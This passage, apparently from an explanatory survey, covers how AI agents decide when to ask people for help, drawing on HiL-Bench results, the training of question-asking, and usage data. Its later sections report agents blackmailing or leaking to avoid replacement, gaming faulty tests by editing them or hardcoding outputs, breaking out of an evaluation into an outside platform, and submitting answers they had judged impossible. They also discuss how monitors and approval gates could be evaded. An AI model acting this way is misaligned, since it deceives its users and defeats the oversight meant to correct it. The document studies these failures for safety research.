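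Liaw and Plaut's algorithm avoids this by experimenting only within a trusted region. For a run of a million steps, the region extends to a distance of about 14, the natural logarithm of a million. The agent always abstains outside the region. The algorithm divides the region into small cells, and the agent commits in each cell until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful. If the reward falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, a single mistake loses no more than about 14 points. With the inputs from the last example, the agent would abstain on the 7% that fall outside the region, even if committing would have been safe.

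For any fixed distribution of inputs, average regret approaches zero as runs get longer, though again very slowly in many dimensions. Errors are also less serious in this model than in one with traps, because a long enough run can make up for any single loss, while an agent in Hell can never leave.

The second impossibility result shows that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee an average regret that approaches zero when inputs get further away as runs get longer. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and every input lies at a distance of 1,000. Committing always earns 1 in one possible world and always earns −999 in another. If the agent never commits, it misses 1,000 points in the first world, and if it commits even once, it loses at least 999 in the second. The agent could tell which world it is in by asking a mentor once, but on its own it can find out only by committing.

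## Language-model agents that can ask a person

An agent built on a large language model can ask for help in words. Developers give it a tool that sends a question to a person, and the agent calls this tool the same way it runs a program or searches a database. There is usually no separate deferral policy, so the network that does the task also decides whether and when to ask, and what to say.

The CoinRun agent needed a better player to take over, but a language-model agent often needs only a missing piece of information. Suppose a user asks a database agent to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing season but doesn't say how short a quick stop is. A stronger model couldn't work out the cut-off either, because only the user knows it. Once the agent has that number, it can finish the job alone. This is clarification in Lin and colleagues' sense, since the agent never gives up control.

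The signals described earlier detect such gaps poorly. The request looks like thousands of others, so a novelty detector won't flag it, and the agent can be highly confident in a query that uses the wrong cut-off. The agent has to notice that a fact is missing and that searching won't find it.

### Hidden gaps in coding and database tasks

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice "blockers", which are gaps that prevent a correct solution until someone fills them. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, started with 300 tasks of a kind that strong models could already do. Half involve fixing or extending real software, and half involve writing SQL database queries. Annotators then edited the instructions, and sometimes the code or the database, so that each task contained three to five blockers, 1,131 in all.

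In 42% of blockers, a necessary fact is missing, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as quick. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for countries in the Middle East, which users would list differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names places in the south.

Reviewers rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could guess, such as a standard port number, and any blocker whose answer gave away another. Two automatic checks then required reference models to fail at least 95% of the time when they could not ask, and at least one model to succeed close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

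An agent finds most of the gaps only after it starts work. When Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases, it asked about 11% of the blockers, compared with 63% when it had access. An agent therefore can't do well by asking all its questions at the start.

Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, simulates the person who answers, using a list of the task's blockers and their answers. If the agent's question targets a blocker, the model returns the stored answer; otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question that covers two blockers gets one answer, and a very broad question gets none. The simulated person accepted 91% of the questions that humans had labeled relevant, and 97% of the questions it accepted had that label.

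This expert is stricter than most people, who would respond to a vague question by asking what the agent meant. In other ways it is ideal, because it replies immediately and its stored answers are always right.

### Scoring the questions

Elfeki and colleagues score an agent's questions with two numbers. Precision, P, is the share of its questions that target a blocker. Recall, R, is the share of the blockers that it asks about. Their main measure, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

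Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a task has four blockers and an agent asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different blocker. Precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4, so Ask-F1, their harmonic mean, is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / 1.35, or 0.67. Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. In the paper's example, an agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

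The measure implies a threshold for asking. If each relevant question resolves a different blocker, Ask-F1 simplifies to 2h/(n + k), where h is the number of relevant questions, n the number of all questions and k the number of blockers. One more question, with a chance q of finding a new blocker, raises the expected score if

q > h/(n + k),

which is half the current score. The agent in the example should therefore ask again if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the question will help. Under the cost rule for a single decision, the threshold depended on how much harm a failure would do. Here it doesn't, so a question about the colour of a button counts as much as one about which patient records to delete.

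### What the first models did

Elfeki and colleagues measured success by pass@3, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of three attempts. Their preprint and the version on Scale AI's website give somewhat different results. The table uses the website version, in which every Ask-F1 score is consistent with the precision and recall beside it, which isn't true of the preprint's software results.

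| Model | Pass@3 with full information | Pass@3 when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
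| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

In the preprint, Claude Opus 4.6 solves 38% of database tasks and 12% of software tasks when it must ask, so the overall result is the same in both versions. Some details differ. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex's precision on database tasks is 25% in the preprint and 55% in the other version.

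Success falls so steeply partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers, independently. It would ask about all four in 14% of attempts, and would have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39% success rate on database tasks, even though the model asked about most of the blockers. The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4, far below its actual 17%, so its questions must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

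Every model succeeded less often on the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models know ordinary engineering practice so well that they fill a gap with a common pattern, whereas they can more easily recognise that a business term is undefined.

### How the models failed

Elfeki and colleagues also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. In most of their failures, the GPT models acted confidently on wrong beliefs. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it used a database column that the documentation described as nonexistent. Each database task had roughly four blockers, and one question can resolve only one of them. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per task, so it had little chance of succeeding by asking.

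Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per database task, and it was the only model to state in its reasoning that a task couldn't be done. But it sometimes submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues report this in 45% of its "alignment" failures, the category for pursuing the wrong objective or making things up, though that is only nine of 20 database attempts. Better detection of uncertainty wouldn't help in such cases, because the agent already detects it and carries on.

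Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, an average of 6.6 per task, but many were too broad to get an answer. Being able to ask also changed the cause of most of its failures in using other tools, from never taking the crucial step to taking it wrongly.

The classifier gave nearly the same labels when run twice, so it is consistent, but the researchers checked its accuracy only by reviewing samples by hand. The differences between models are large enough to be useful, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

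### Newer models and commercial products

The newest models do much better than these older ones. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. GPT 6 Astra has 65.32. Scale Labs doesn't label the score, but the values look like the percentage of the 300 tasks that each model solved.

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33 in this ranking, but older text on the same page lists its combined pass@3 as 24%, so the new scores are best compared only with each other. Even so, a rise from 38 to 77 between two Claude models is large. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7, and GPT 5.6 Sol lower than GPT 5.5, which suggests that greater general capability doesn't automatically make a model better at asking for help. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so some of the gain may come from training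 on similar tasks.

The ranking tests every model in nearly the same way, with an instruction that a knowledgeable person is available and that the agent should ask when it can't resolve something. Commercial coding agents come with their own instructions and tools, together called a harness. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran several of these products on HiL-Bench tasks, first as shipped and then with instructions tuned to encourage questions:

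| Product and model | Pass@3 as shipped | Pass@3 with tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT 5.5 | 7% | 53% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 15% |

Both products have a built-in tool for asking the user questions, but the agents rarely used it. Trinh and colleagues say some harnesses strongly discourage questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code. This is a bad rule for tasks where missing information becomes apparent only during the work.

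Codex and Claude Code responded to different wording. Telling Codex that it must ask, and would fail the task otherwise, raised the number of questions it asked from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt. The same instruction raised Claude Code's pass@3 to only 12%. Claude Code responded better when Trinh and colleagues removed a clause that let it skip a question if it thought the codebase held the answer. It had been using that clause to infer answers that the codebase didn't contain.

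The same model may ask or stay silent depending on a few sentences in its instructions. This gives developers a quick way to improve an agent, but people who rely on it to ask could lose that improvement the next time the instructions change. Trinh and colleagues concluded that, even with the best instructions they found, users could not trust these agents to raise the gaps they encountered. Their tests date from May 2026, before the models at the top of the current ranking.

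### Training a model to ask, or to manage without

Training can also change how an agent asks. Elfeki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others. Ask-F1 gives no feedback until the end of an attempt, so they replaced it with a reward that also scores each question during the attempt. A question that targets a blocker earns 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated question loses 0.1. At the end, the model receives an additional reward equal to the share of blockers it found.

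| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Pass@3 before | Pass@3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

Training on one kind of task also improved asking on the other. Training on software alone seems to have raised Ask-F1 on database tasks to about 30%, and training on databases alone raised it on software tasks to about 12%. Elfeki and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting what it can't resolve. The gains in task success are less certain than the gains in asking, because a gain of 13 percentage points on 30 tasks is only about four tasks.

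Part of the transfer may also have a simpler explanation. The reward has a term for finding blockers but none for solving the task. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one adds 0.3 plus 0.25 to the reward, so asking raises the expected reward if the chance of finding one is above about 15%. Since every task contains at least three blockers, a model could learn that it should always ask some questions, which would help on either kind of task. Testing it on complete instructions, where the right number of questions is zero, would distinguish this habit from real judgement about when to ask.

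*EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used an expert to train a model that would later work without one. While training on mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model could consult up to three copies of a 32-billion-parameter model. At first it received all their replies. Later, it received each reply with probability 1/s at training step s, so by step 100 it received one in a hundred on average. In the final test it had no expert to consult.

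The model trained with experts averaged 64.1 on three sets of competition problems, compared with 59.2 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 42.5 before training. The untrained model averaged 49.4 when it could call on the experts. The experts had to add something to the model's own abilities for the training to help more than ordinary reinforcement learning. When they were copies of the model's starting version, the average was 58.9, no better than training without them.

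Song and colleagues mention a penalty for consulting, but the reward they define depends only on the answer and its format. Consulting was useful only if it led to a right answer, and the model learned to consult less because the replies eventually stopped and it had to find the answer itself.

This works for mathematics because the problem contains everything needed to solve it. It would not work for the quick pit stops example, because one user might mean under three seconds and another under 25, and a model could not learn from practice which one a user means. The reward of Elfeki and colleagues trains a model to recognize what it can't find out alone, and EAPO trains it to rely less on others for what it can work out itself. An agent needs both skills, and it also needs to tell the two situations apart, which neither reward trains directly.

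### Questions and interruptions in everyday use

Benchmark designers deliberately leave gaps in the information they give agents. The best evidence from ordinary work is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed half a million interactive sessions with Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

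More experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer checking every action and instead stepping in when something looks wrong.

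The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of its own stops, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get missing passwords or access in 12%. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of their interruptions. In some of those cases, the agent presumably should have asked.

The study doesn't show how good the questions were. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping. The study counts questions but can't measure what HiL-Bench calls recall, because nobody knows how many gaps the agent didn't ask about. If hard tasks contain five times as many gaps as easy ones, an agent can ask twice as often on hard tasks and still miss most of what it should ask about.

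### Asking when there is a shortcut

Unlike in the cases so far, an agent sometimes has something to gain by keeping quiet. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested models in simulated companies. Models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to reach their goals or avoid replacement, often despite direct commands not to.

In a 2025 experiment, Francesca Gomez gave ten models in the blackmail scenario an escalation channel through which they could report their problem to someone else. The channel cut the rate of harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%, but the experiment covered only one scenario, in which blackmail was the obvious move without the channel.

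Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, repeated the idea with a more ordinary temptation. Eight models had to solve nine programming problems whose automatic tests were faulty, so that a correct solution could fail. An agent could cheat by hardcoding the expected outputs or editing the tests. Gomez varied whether it had a tool for reporting a fault and whether it had a written policy against cheating, with 360 attempts under each condition:

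| What the agent had | Attempts with cheating | Attempts with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | – |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy | 9.7% | – |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never cheated, and the agents solved about as many problems as before. The other two, both Gemini models, still cheated. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither.

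The tool's own effect is hard to isolate because its instructions included the advice that reporting a fault was always better than gaming the tests. A single sentence against cheating, without the tool, lowered the rate to 16.9%, nearly as much as the tool did. Gomez suggests testing a neutrally worded tool to separate its effect from that of the advice.

Ignorance does not explain most of the agents' silence. Across all the experiments, their visible reasoning or code comments raised a concern about the tests in 44% of attempts, but their submitted answers did so in only 12%. The agents could always have mentioned the fault in their answers, without any special tool.

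Of the 154 reports that agents filed, 153 correctly described the fault, and agents also cheated in only two of the attempts in which they filed a report. Agents may have chosen to report in the attempts where they were least inclined to cheat, so these figures don't show that reporting prevents cheating. The comparison between conditions is better evidence of whether it does.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were given tasks that were impossible as set up. Instead of reporting this, they looked for workarounds and eventually broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Gomez, OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns. A reporting channel might have helped, but only if the agents preferred using it to looking for a workaround. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced their habit of probing outside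 their limits.

### A gate outside the agent's control

An agent that decides for itself when to ask a person may fail to ask for several reasons. It may not notice the problem, like the GPT models in HiL-Bench. It may notice the problem but continue without asking, like Claude Opus 4.6. Or it may have a goal that the person would interfere with, as in the off-switch game. Better training or instructions can reduce the first two failures. In the third, the agent deliberately avoids asking, so something other than the agent has to decide when to involve a person.

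A separate gate, like the deferral policies in earlier sections, provides this. Claude Code has both arrangements. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page, the agent asks for clarification as needed, but also needs permission to run commands or edit files. The agent can't waive the permission requirement, but the user can, and the Anthropic figures show that many users do.

If an agent needs approval for every action, users may switch the requirement off, and approval fatigue makes it less useful even when they leave it on. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt them much less often. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, that figure is Claude's own estimate, and a real system would also have to recognise irreversible actions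 that the agent made look routine, whether accidentally or deliberately.

A gate can also use an agent's visible reasoning to decide when to involve a person, even if the agent hasn't asked for help. When Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that a task was impossible and submitted an answer anyway, a monitor reading its reasoning could have sent the task to a person. In Gomez's experiments, monitoring the agents' visible reasoning and comments identified the fault in 38% of the attempts where a reporting tool was available. Adding the agents' own reports raised this to 48%, and each source caught faults that the other missed. But this monitoring depends on the agent writing down what it is thinking, which a deceptive agent would avoid.

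Suppose an agent asks about 80% of the dangerous actions it considers, and a gate stops 75% of the rest. Then 5% go ahead unseen. If the agent stops asking, the gate alone lets through 25%, which is five times as many, but without the gate all of them would go ahead. The 25% figure assumes that the gate is as good at catching the actions the agent would have asked about as the ones it wouldn't. If the agent and the gate both miss the same disguised commands, the gate adds little.

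A gate also cannot replace the agent's questions. When the database agent asks permission to run its pit-stop query, the user sees a harmless command that reads some data and counts the rows. The wrong cut-off is easy to miss because it is one number in the middle of a line. The user will probably approve the query, because the agent asked only for permission to run it and never asked what "quick" meant.
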